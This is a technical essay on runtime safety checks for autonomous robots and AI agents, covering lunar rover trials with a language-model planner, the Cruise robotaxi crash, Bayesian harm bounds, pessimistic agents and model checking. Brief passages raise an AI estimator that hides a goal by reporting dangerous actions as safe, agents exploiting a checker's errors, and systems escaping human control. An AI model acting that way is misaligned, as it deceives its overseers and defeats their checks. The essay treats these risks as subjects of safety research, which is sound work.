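The bound leaves out the time the rover needs to prepare for a measurement. In one delivery, the inventory had the locations of three items mixed up, and the rover had already picked up its cargo when the check required a plate reading. The rover needs an empty gripper to read a plate, so it spent more than eight minutes putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again.

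The third theorem concerns termination. Huang and colleagues prove that every run ends with probability 1, either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. This requires more than the safety theorem does:

- The rover can observe every fact that matters, and apart from permission from Earth it can do so at any time.
- Every action has some chance of succeeding and some chance of producing clear evidence.
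- A plan of limited length always exists, and the planner always finds one.

If no action fails, the planner needs at most 4|P| + 2|A| + N + 2 rounds of planning, where |P| is the number of facts, |A| the number of sensing actions and N the largest number of changes that can happen by themselves. The number of rounds is limited because almost every round either settles an unknown fact or uses up a guess, and there are finitely many of each. For the power repairs, which have 355 facts, the limit is 1,523 rounds. Even when actions failed at the measured rate, the trials took a median of 4 rounds and a maximum of 25.

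Nobody can prove that a language model always finds a plan when one exists, so the software also stops after 80 skills or 200 calls to the planner. These limits can end a mission early, but the safety theorem still holds.

### The trials

Huang and colleagues used two kinds of simulation and no physical rover. In the simpler kind, a search program made plans in a randomly sampled world. The researchers could corrupt its plans by moving the irreversible action to the start or deleting the sensing steps before it, and could falsify any share of the inventory. In the full simulations, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash controlled a rover in a physics simulator of a base near the lunar south pole.

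A hazardous action here is an irreversible action that starts while one of its preconditions is false. With sound observations, AKR executed none in 21,000 simple trials, even when every plan with an irreversible action was faulty or every inventory entry was false. The cautious rule also executed none. The optimistic rule executed a hazardous action in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials at every rate of planner faults. Trials without failures can only put an upper bound on a failure rate, not show that it is zero, but here they agree with a proof whose assumptions the simulation satisfied.

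The optimistic rule failed mainly because false preconditions went unchecked, not because of the faults that the researchers had injected. They replayed all 2,033 of its trials with a hazardous action. In 1,405, nobody had ever checked the false precondition, and in 616 a measurement had been inconclusive. A false inventory entry was to blame in only 12. The rule lets the planner act on assumptions, so the planner has little need to check them. Even without injected faults, just 48 of the 1,938 plans that contained an irreversible action included any sensing before it.

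The full simulations produced the same result. In 58 runs under AKR, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The check withheld all 23, and no hazardous action occurred. In 36 runs under the optimistic rule, the rover executed all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. It released cargo onto an occupied stand six times, and the cargo ended up on the ground. It also pulled a module out of a live unit twice.

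| 27 full simulations per rule | AKR | Cautious rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time, as a multiple of the fastest successful run on the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

These times leave out the computing time of the language model, which came to a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR.

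The cautious rule was slower and sometimes trapped the rover. A rover holding an unidentified item could not read the plate, because its gripper was full. It could not put the item down either, because it didn't know whether the shelf was free. The researchers searched for a valid plan in 30 sampled states of this kind and found none in 29. In such states, AKR lets the rover try to put the item on the shelf.

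Conventional fixed procedures were safe but inflexible. On seven missions with unexpected faults, they completed none, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs. They were faster on routine deliveries, taking less than eight minutes compared with 20 for AKR.

The researchers also made the observations unreliable, which breaks an assumption of the safety theorem. AKR executed no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. It executed hazardous actions in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. Such actions were rare because a wrong reading is dangerous only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action, and these missions contain few irreversible actions. Still, at an error rate of 5%, a robot running ten missions a day would execute a hazardous action about once every seven weeks.

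In the full simulations, the sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time overall, well within the range that produced no failures. But the error rate was 0.57% for plate readings and 4.69% for readings of what the gripper held. The simple trials also drew each error independently. If a dirty lens or a bad viewing angle causes an error, a second look will probably repeat it, and Huang and colleagues say they have not yet tested correlated errors.

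### Actions that look reversible but can injure

All the hazards in this study concern equipment and cargo. To protect people with the same rule, engineers have to redefine which actions count as irreversible. The lunar definition does not suit a hospital, for example.

Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if the rover can never return to the state it started from, whatever that state was. If the rover can undo the action from even one starting state, it counts as reversible. This works on the Moon because they treat removing a module from a dead unit and removing one from a live unit as separate actions. Only removing one from a live unit is irreversible, and telemetry shows the rover which action it is about to perform.

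The hospital robot has no such telemetry. The lunar definition makes Unplug reversible because the robot can plug the trolley in again if the device on it is idle. This allows the robot to unplug the trolley without knowing whether a patient is on the device. Adding "Oxygen is false" as a precondition doesn't help, because a reversible action is allowed to run while a precondition is unknown.

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a more suitable definition because it specifies the states in which an action must be reversible. An action a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if the same sequence of actions, called the reverse plan, restores the original state after a runs in any state in S where it can run. If S contains only states with an idle device, PlugIn is a reverse plan for Unplug.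 If S also contains states with a patient whom Unplug would injure, and no action can make the fact Injured false, then Unplug has no reverse plan. For safety, S should be the whole belief state.

Software can search for reverse plans automatically. Deciding whether a reasonably short one exists for all states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The search is harder still when a formula restricts the states. Faber and colleagues use general-purpose logic solvers for the search.

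Even a correct search shows only that the model's facts return to their old values. If the model has no fact for injury, PlugIn restores every fact in the model, and the search classes Unplug as reversible even though a patient may have spent minutes without oxygen. Engineers therefore need a stricter test for people, one that requires full evidence for any action that could injure someone in at least one state the robot considers possible.

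| Action | Can the robot put things back? | Possible injury | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look from a distance | Nothing to put back | None | None |
| Unplug the trolley | Yes, by plugging it in | A patient loses oxygen | All preconditions true |
| Push the trolley | Yes, by pushing it back | A tube pulls out, or a wheel runs over a foot | All preconditions true |
| Lower a bed rail | Yes, by raising it | A patient falls | All preconditions true |
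| Try a cupboard door with very little force | Yes, by closing it | None, if the force is low enough | No precondition false |

The lunar experiments show why this classification matters. They treat picking up and placing items as reversible, but in five of the 58 runs under AKR, an item ended up on the ground, where the rover has no skill for picking it up, and the planner gave up. None of these drops counts as a hazardous action, because the definition covers only irreversible actions. Under the same classification, a robot on a hospital ward could drop an item on a patient without that counting as a hazardous action.

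The lunar model also assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts and changes nothing. This is reasonable for a gripper closing on an empty slot, but a robot that pushes a trolley on the false assumption that nobody is standing behind it could hit someone.

If almost everything a robot does near people could injure someone, the stricter test requires full evidence for almost every action, and AKR becomes the cautious rule, with its longer missions and its traps. To avoid this, engineers can give the robot gentler versions of its actions, slow and weak enough to hurt nobody even when a guess is wrong. The robot can then explore with these versions and need full evidence only for its other actions.

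Requests to Earth carry over to the hospital quite well. In the lunar model, permission is a precondition, and the rover can find out whether it holds only by asking, so the check needs no special rule for it. A nurse's permission to unplug a trolley could work the same way. However, Huang and colleagues assume that Earth's decision never changes during a run, while a nurse's answer may be out of date ten minutes later, when another patient is on the device. The permission would have to expire, or the nurse would have to lock the trolley's spare outlets when giving permission.

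Checking preconditions also cannot reveal a danger that nobody wrote down, such as the infusion pump that draws its power through the trolley. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm that it is right. The paper's procedure, BLACKSWAN, looks for reasons the action might be wrong. A language model predicts the action's effect, suggests specific ways the prediction could fail, and tests each suggestion against earlier observations or new ones. The action runs only if every suggestion turns out to be false.

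Before the robot runs Unplug, a language model might suggest that something else is drawing power from the trolley, and the robot could follow the cables to check. This offers some protection against gaps in the world model, but no guarantee, because the language model may not mention the pump. Engineers can add the language model to AKR without weakening the safety theorem, as long as it can block actions but cannot approve any that the main check has withheld.

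### When stopping is safe

When a check blocks a robot's action, the robot has to do something else, and usually it stops. Many vehicles are designed to get out of the way before stopping. On 2 October 2023, a vehicle carrying out this kind of fallback seriously injured a woman in San Francisco.

A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Cruise (2024) published a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

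| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the taxi back |
| 5.8 | The software detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop |
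| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

After a frontal collision with a person, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The software used tracking data from just before the impact to determine where the taxi had been hit. The laser sensors detected only one of her legs, which was raised towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, which also contributed.

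Unlike the Uber vehicle in Arizona, this one did not need to recognise a pedestrian, because its collision software treats every object that is not a vehicle as a person. It was wrong about where she was, and it had no good evidence of her position because it had been losing track of her for more than a second. According to Exponent, the detector chooses between front, rear, left and right. If it could also output "unknown", its output would have reflected the evidence better. The taxi would then have stayed still under AKR's rule for irreversible actions, with "nobody is under or against the car" as a precondition for moving.

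Even with the rule, the check would have let the taxi move if the detector had still reported a definite side impact and the software had taken this as proof that nobody was in front of the wheels. The safety theorem holds only if definite answers are right, and this one was wrong. There were signs of the error, since the wheel that ran over her triggered the anti-lock brakes and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The wheel speeds finally made the taxi stop, but it never detected that somebody was trapped.

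In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) concludes that the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest risk available. Koopman also points out that remote operators connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. A short wait would have let them see what had happened. Exponent similarly judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

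Exponent worked for Cruise, and Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's report before publication. Koopman recommends reading it as the most favourable account Cruise could give. The findings about the second movement are hardly favourable, though, and they agree with what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles and stated that the taxi would have remained stationary with the new version. NHTSA closed its investigation on the basis of that recall. By then Cruise had stopped operating, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025).

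A vehicle should not always stay where it stops. If it stops on a railway crossing, for example, it is in more danger staying than moving. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* summarises a separate investigation into Cruise vehicles that braked too hard or got stuck in the road, both of which the agency notes can raise the risk of a crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded taxis encouraged Cruise to make them pull over so quickly.

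Stopping therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other action. A certified hold includes a proof that the rover cannot safely run the blocked action, but the proof does not show that waiting is harmless. Waiting on the Moon mostly causes delay, whereas the hospital robot might stop halfway between two sockets while a patient's device runs on its battery.

Rintanen's algorithm, which calculated how much charge the trolley needs at each distance from a socket, can determine in advance where the robot may stop. The calculation must include the time that sensing takes. Suppose the battery will last another 240 seconds and the robot needs 30 seconds to plug the device in again. It must finish any sensing within 240 − 30 = 210 seconds, a deadline like the one for reaching Earth before it sets. If a nurse takes 300 seconds to answer a question, the robot cannot wait and must return to the socket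 at once.

Returning also has preconditions. If a visitor may have stepped behind the trolley and the robot can't check, moving might injure the visitor and waiting might injure the patient. The rule for irreversible actions forbids the move, but it doesn't make waiting safer. Engineers can try to keep the robot out of such situations by requiring a clear view and a free route before it pulls out the plug. If they can't rule these situations out, no plan is safe in every possible state, and the robot has to compare how likely each injury is.

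## Bounding the probability of harm

The robot stranded between two sockets may injure a visitor by moving or the patient by waiting, so no plan is safe under every hypothesis. Engineers can instead limit the probability of harm, for example to 5% for each action. This limit would be easy to check if the robot knew the right probabilities. Usually, though, it has several hypotheses that imply different probabilities of harm, and it doesn't know which one is true.

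Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove limits on the probability of harm for this situation. Each hypothesis is a complete probabilistic model, which gives a probability to everything the robot might observe and to harm. The robot starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

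posterior ∝ prior × probability that the hypothesis gave to the data

Engineers can define harm as any event that either happens or doesn't. An execution check then estimates the probability of harm for each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is above the limit.

### An average of 4.2% and a cautious estimate of 30%

Suppose the robot is considering Unplug and has three hypotheses about the trolley.

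| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: nobody depends on the plug | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay: a worn relay sometimes stops the oxygen device | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Pump: an infusion pump draws its power through the trolley | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average probability of injury, weighted by the posteriors, is 4.2%. This is below 5%, so a check that uses the average lets the robot pull the plug.

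The simpler of the paper's two rules picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's probability of injury as the estimate. Here it picks the relay hypothesis, so the estimate is 0.3. The check compares this estimate with the limit and blocks the action. The product, 0.024, would pass, but the rule uses it only to pick the hypothesis.

If the pump hypothesis is true, the real probability of injury is 0.9, three times the estimate. The check still blocks the action, but only because 0.3 also exceeds the limit. Suppose instead that the posteriors are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, and that the relay causes an injury only 4% of the time. The relay hypothesis again has the largest product, 0.020 against 0.018, so the estimate is 4%. This is within the limit, so the robot pulls the plug, even though the chance of injury is 90% if the pump hypothesis is true.

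This does not contradict the theorem, which promises only that the estimate is high enough once the robot has enough data. It rests on four assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is on the robot's list and has a prior above zero.
- The list is countable, meaning that the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No two hypotheses give the same probabilities to all observations.
- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.

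Under these assumptions the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so from some point on it is the highest. Let p and h be the posterior and probability of harm of the true hypothesis, and p′ and h′ those of the hypothesis that the rule picks. Then

p × h′ ≥ p′ × h′ ≥ p × h

The left-hand inequality holds because p is the highest posterior, and the right-hand one holds because the rule selects the largest product. Dividing by p gives h′ ≥ h, so the estimate is at least as high as the real probability. If the pump hypothesis is true, the left-hand inequality fails, because 0.02 is less than 0.08. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and the robot can't tell from its posteriors whether it has enough.

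### Data that depend on the robot's own actions

A planning agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. The paper's other rule allows for this. The robot ranks its hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

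α < δ × prior of the true hypothesis

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real probability of harm never exceeds the estimate, at any time and for any action. The true hypothesis must still be on a countable list with a positive prior, but the robot needs no minimum amount of data.

If the three trolley hypotheses have equal priors and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. With α = 0.016, the robot keeps the pump hypothesis and the estimate is 0.9. With α = 0.05, it drops the pump hypothesis and the estimate falls to 0.3, but the theorem guarantees a high enough estimate with a probability of only about 85%.

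The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and the robot assigns 50% probability each to "fair" and to "lands heads 80% of the time". The reciprocal for "fair" starts at 1/0.5 = 2. After heads, the posterior of "fair" drops to 38% and the reciprocal rises to 2.6. After tails, the posterior rises to 71% and the reciprocal drops to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the reciprocal after one flip is still 2 on average. In general, the reciprocal never rises on average when the data come from the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below a twentieth of its prior, and the robot never drops it.

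To choose α, engineers need a lower bound on the prior of the true hypothesis, although they don't know which hypothesis that is. The bound on the probability of harm also applies to each action separately, so they have to divide the total permitted risk among the actions, as with any probability budget.

More data will not always distinguish a dangerous hypothesis from a harmless one. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when patients are injured and another predicts when the ward's log records an injury. As long as the log is accurate, both fit the data equally well. If somebody tampers with the log, the data match the hypothesis about records and count against the one about injuries. With a small enough α, the robot is likely to keep both until the log is first wrong. If the hypothesis about injuries also classifies tampering as harm, the check can block the first action that would tamper with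 the log.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent knows. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features count toward the reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, which the agent initially treats as equally likely. The reward for an action is the number of its features that count, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the agent dies. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best action in a typical game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the check rejects every action. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each check and limit.

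| Estimate used by the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true hypothesis, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over hypotheses | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious, like the next row |
| Highest among kept hypotheses, α near 0 | Few deaths but little reward, because the check rejects almost every action |
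| Highest among kept hypotheses, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because the check rejects few actions |

Even a check that uses the true probability of harm would permit many deaths if its limit were 10% per action. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, would die with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

For middling values of α, the rule performed much like the average, and sometimes produced both more deaths and less reward than it. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for these values. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, where the agent does almost nothing. With larger values, the estimate was still high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a check with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

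### An agent that plans for the worst plausible model

Caution can also be part of the planning itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that seeks rewards and has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step the agent works as follows:

1. It keeps its most probable world models until their total posterior exceeds a fraction β.
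2. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest such value.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posteriors, and works out what the mentor would earn.
4. If the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if its own best plan is worth zero, it lets the mentor choose. Otherwise it follows its plan.

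With the trolley posteriors, β = 0.95 would keep the harmless and relay hypotheses, and β = 0.99 would keep all three.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a robot cutting off a patient's oxygen. With at least the following probability, the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior of a world model that agrees with the truth until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Because of this agreement, the ratio of its posterior to the true model's stays fixed until E happens. By the argument about share prices, its posterior therefore probably never falls very low. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps this model. In it, a plan that causes E at once is worth nothing, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

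The engineers don't have to describe E or even think of it. They only need a list of world models broad enough to include the true one and this pessimistic copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within given limits on time and memory. Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to protecting people from a harm that nobody wrote down.

However, the theorem does not cover the mentor's actions. If a robot has already cut off one patient's oxygen, the event has a precedent, and the theorem covers only narrower events, such as a second case, each with its own w. It covers delayed harm only if a program within the same limits could recognise that the action will probably cause the harm.

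The required pessimism is extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a large negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the true model's posterior is already high when the agent takes over.

They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They do not show how long this takes. In a plain-language post about the paper, Cohen admits that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made it safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and probably has less chance of ever outperforming the mentor. The exact method also takes far too much computation to run.

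Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a practical version. An adversary learns a world model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best model does, and the agent trains inside that model. To limit the loss of usefulness, Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, rather than about every far-fetched possibility. This would help, but engineers would have to identify the dangerous questions in advance, which the original theorem did not require.

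Cohen also argues that an agent too pessimistic to act fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true of an agent that writes reports, but not of a robot keeping a patient's device on battery power. Doing nothing could harm the patient, so the robot would need a mentor who answers in time.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these methods rely on posteriors that nobody can calculate exactly for a realistic list of hypotheses. A neural network would have to estimate them, and it might underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that the agent proposing the actions learns to exploit the network's errors. The network might even have acquired a goal that it can reach by reporting that dangerous actions are safe.

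Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at LawZero, a research organisation in Montréal, address the possibility of such a hidden goal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training is unusual in two ways. First, most text in the data is recorded as a claim somebody made, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that …", so the predictor has to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. Second, the training uses only a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers once people use them. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested.

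The guardrail, which is the paper's execution check, asks the predictor for the probability p of a harmful event in two cases, with and without the release of an answer. It then compares the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by a threshold or more. The same test can apply to an action. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds. It allows one that raises the probability from 50% to 51%, which adds only 0.04, although both increases are one percentage point. The test also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. The paper leaves cases where it isn't to a separate analysis, so the guardrail cannot be used to decide whether the robot between the sockets should move.

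The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of the harmful event above a level set by the designers even with the guardrail in place. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their training error, which measures how far they are from the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

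The proof only adds up the groups, so the safety argument depends on C and R being small. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either in practice, but argues that C is small because nothing in the training points towards harm. For R, it gives the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The predictor would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

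That number illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors could then be close to 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper concedes that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors line up with changes that hardly affect the training error. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group could disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

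Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply to several other objections:

- **A capable predictor might learn to steer the world so that its predictions come true.** They reply that no outcome of a released answer affects the current training run, even in the choice of which version to keep. Later outcomes can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a new run.
- **The predictor might know about a danger and not report it.** A second component proposes explanations in plain statements, and the predictor has to give each one a probability that feeds into its answer. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some knowledge may never appear in words.
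- **A system that only predicts could not compete with agents.** They would put any planning in separate code that people can audit, with the predictor as its guardrail. The safety of the resulting agent is outside the theorem.

The theorem also does not cover mistakes that result from too little data or computation. It measures safety against the posterior, meaning what the available data support, rather than against the real world. In the trolley example, a perfect predictor would report the posterior average, 4.2%. If the pump hypothesis is true, the real probability of harm is 90%, even though the predictor has worked as intended. The theorem is about harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a system gradually escaping human control. On the ward, it removes that source of danger but not the most likely one, which is that the robot injures a patient through a single mistake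 caused by too little data or computation.

### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

The harm bounds and the pessimistic agent's theorem both require the true hypothesis to be on the list, and the LawZero predictor's accuracy depends on the same assumption. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes this assumption its main objection to the harm bounds. To confirm it, engineers would have to show that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm is possible, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post treats the objection as a description of the work that remains rather than a refutation, since Bengio, Cohen and colleagues state the assumption openly.

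One of their examples shows how badly Bayesian updating can go wrong when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. In hospital terms, suppose that half of all trolleys have a patient on the device, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, 80% and 20%, with equal priors. Each empty trolley multiplies the odds in favour of 20% by four, and each occupied one divides them by four. Once the robot has seen five more empty trolleys than occupied ones, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and it is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. With α = 0.01, it drops the other hypothesis and puts the chance of a patient at 20%, when it is really 50%. In a long enough run, a surplus of this size is certain to occur in each direction, so the robot keeps switching from confidence in one false hypothesis to confidence in the other.

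If the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a hypothesis can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about injuries, which are rare and so have little effect on its overall accuracy.

One reply is to make the list enormous. Cohen and Hutter's list can include every world model that a computer can simulate, and the LawZero paper allows models written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length. The truth is then plausibly on the list, but its prior becomes tiny. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior, a 100-bit hypothesis has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰. A guarantee would require α to be even smaller, and the robot would keep a huge number of hypotheses, including strange ones under which almost any action is a disaster. A short list makes the calculation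 possible but may leave out the infusion pump. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope that partial hypotheses, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, could remove the need for a single complete and correct model, but they have not yet derived a bound that uses them.

### Sets of probabilities

Another approach is to stop requiring exact probabilities. In imprecise probability, a belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the probability of harm has a lower and an upper bound. A cautious agent acts only if the upper bound is acceptable.

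Suppose the engineers can't justify a single prior for the pump hypothesis, and its posterior could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04. If the relay hypothesis stays at 0.08 and the harmless one takes the rest, the average probability of injury ranges from 0.033 to 0.060. The single estimate of 0.042 was below the 5% limit, but the upper bound of 0.060 is above it, so the robot leaves the plug in.

A hypothesis can also be a set of probabilities. The robot can consider the hypothesis that a relay fails between 10% and 40% of the time, rather than exactly 30%, possibly at a rate that varies from day to day. The true rate then only has to lie within that range. In the trolley example, a single hypothesis of "between 20% and 80%" would have included the true figure. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, uses such sets so that no hypothesis has to describe the world completely.

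Cohen and Hutter cite 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui that uses such sets. The planner in this work prepares for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error. Cohen and Hutter object that the planner must already know the approximate probabilities in every state, including the states it is supposed to avoid, and that somebody has to visit those states to measure them.

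Wide ranges may also leave a choice unsettled. Suppose the robot between the sockets has a 1% to 8% probability of injuring the visitor if it moves, and a 3% to 6% probability of injuring the patient if it waits. Neither option is clearly safer, and neither is guaranteed to meet a 5% limit. Comparing the upper bounds favours waiting, although moving could be much safer. Engineers can still use the ranges to see that a better view behind the trolley would help more than a more exact battery reading.

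No range covers an effect that the model leaves out, unless the engineers reserve some probability for "anything at all". If the model puts the probability of injury at p and they reserve a share ε for whatever it omits, the upper limit is

(1 − ε) × p + ε

With p = 1% and ε = 2%, the upper limit on the probability of harm is 2.98%. The reserve protects the patient on the infusion pump only if 2% is large enough, and the robot's data can't establish that. The reserve also raises the upper limit for every action, including waiting, to at least 2%. If the highest allowed probability of harm were 1%, the robot would have no permissible action.

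## Verifying the plan, the checker and the assumptions

A guarantee, whether it covers every execution or only bounds a probability, depends on a proof, a program and a set of assumptions. Any of these can be wrong while the other two are right. An assessor deciding whether the hospital robot may work on a ward therefore needs to check all three, and no single method can do that.

| Question | Method | Sign of a failure |
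|---|---|---|
| Does the plan satisfy the harm constraint in the model? | Model checking or theorem proving | A run of the model that breaks the constraint |
| Does the software implement the checked algorithm? | A proof about the code, or a certificate that a small program can check | The software accepts a plan that the algorithm would reject |
| Do the assumptions hold on the machine and around it? | Tests before use and monitoring during use | A measurement that contradicts an assumption |

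### Model checking the hospital plan

A model checker searches all the states that a plan can reach for one that breaks the constraint. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe the usual input. The plan becomes a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, the initial states, the permitted steps between states, and a label for each state listing the facts that hold there. An extra variable, here called Next, records which action comes next. The constraint is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "in every state from now on" and F means "now or in some later state". For the hospital robot it is

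G ¬(Next = Unplug ∧ Oxygen)

In the contingent plan, the robot runs Look, runs CallNurse if it has seen a patient, and then runs Unplug and Move. The model also needs a variable, Seen, for the robot's own record of whether it has seen a patient. Seen starts out false, Look sets it to the value of Oxygen, and the robot runs CallNurse only if Seen is true.

| Initial state | Next | Plugged | Oxygen | Seen | Clear |
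|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Look | true | true | false | false |
| | CallNurse | true | true | true | false |
| | Unplug | true | false | true | false |
| | Move | false | false | true | false |
| | none | false | false | true | true |
| No patient | Look | true | false | false | false |
| | Unplug | true | false | false | false |
| | Move | false | false | false | false |
| | none | false | false | false | true |

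The variables allow 80 combinations, but the plan reaches only these nine. Unplug is the next action in two of them, and Oxygen is false in both, so the constraint holds.

If the engineers delete Look, Seen stays false, the robot never calls the nurse, and the model checker returns a counterexample:

| Next | Plugged | Oxygen | Seen | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug | true | true | false | false |

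A patient is on the device, the robot has no record of it, and the next action is Unplug.

A small modelling mistake would hide this problem. If the condition for CallNurse tested Oxygen instead of Seen, the plan would pass even without Look, because the robot in the model would act on a fact that the real robot could not know.

The engineers can also use the model checker to find out which assumptions the result depends on. Suppose they add a step that lets somebody connect a patient at any moment. The original plan now fails too, because somebody may connect a patient between Look and Unplug. The counterexample shows that the earlier result assumed this could not happen, even if nobody wrote that assumption down.

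For larger models, a common method is bounded model checking, which looks for a counterexample of length k by building one long logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Prop(s₀, …, sₖ)

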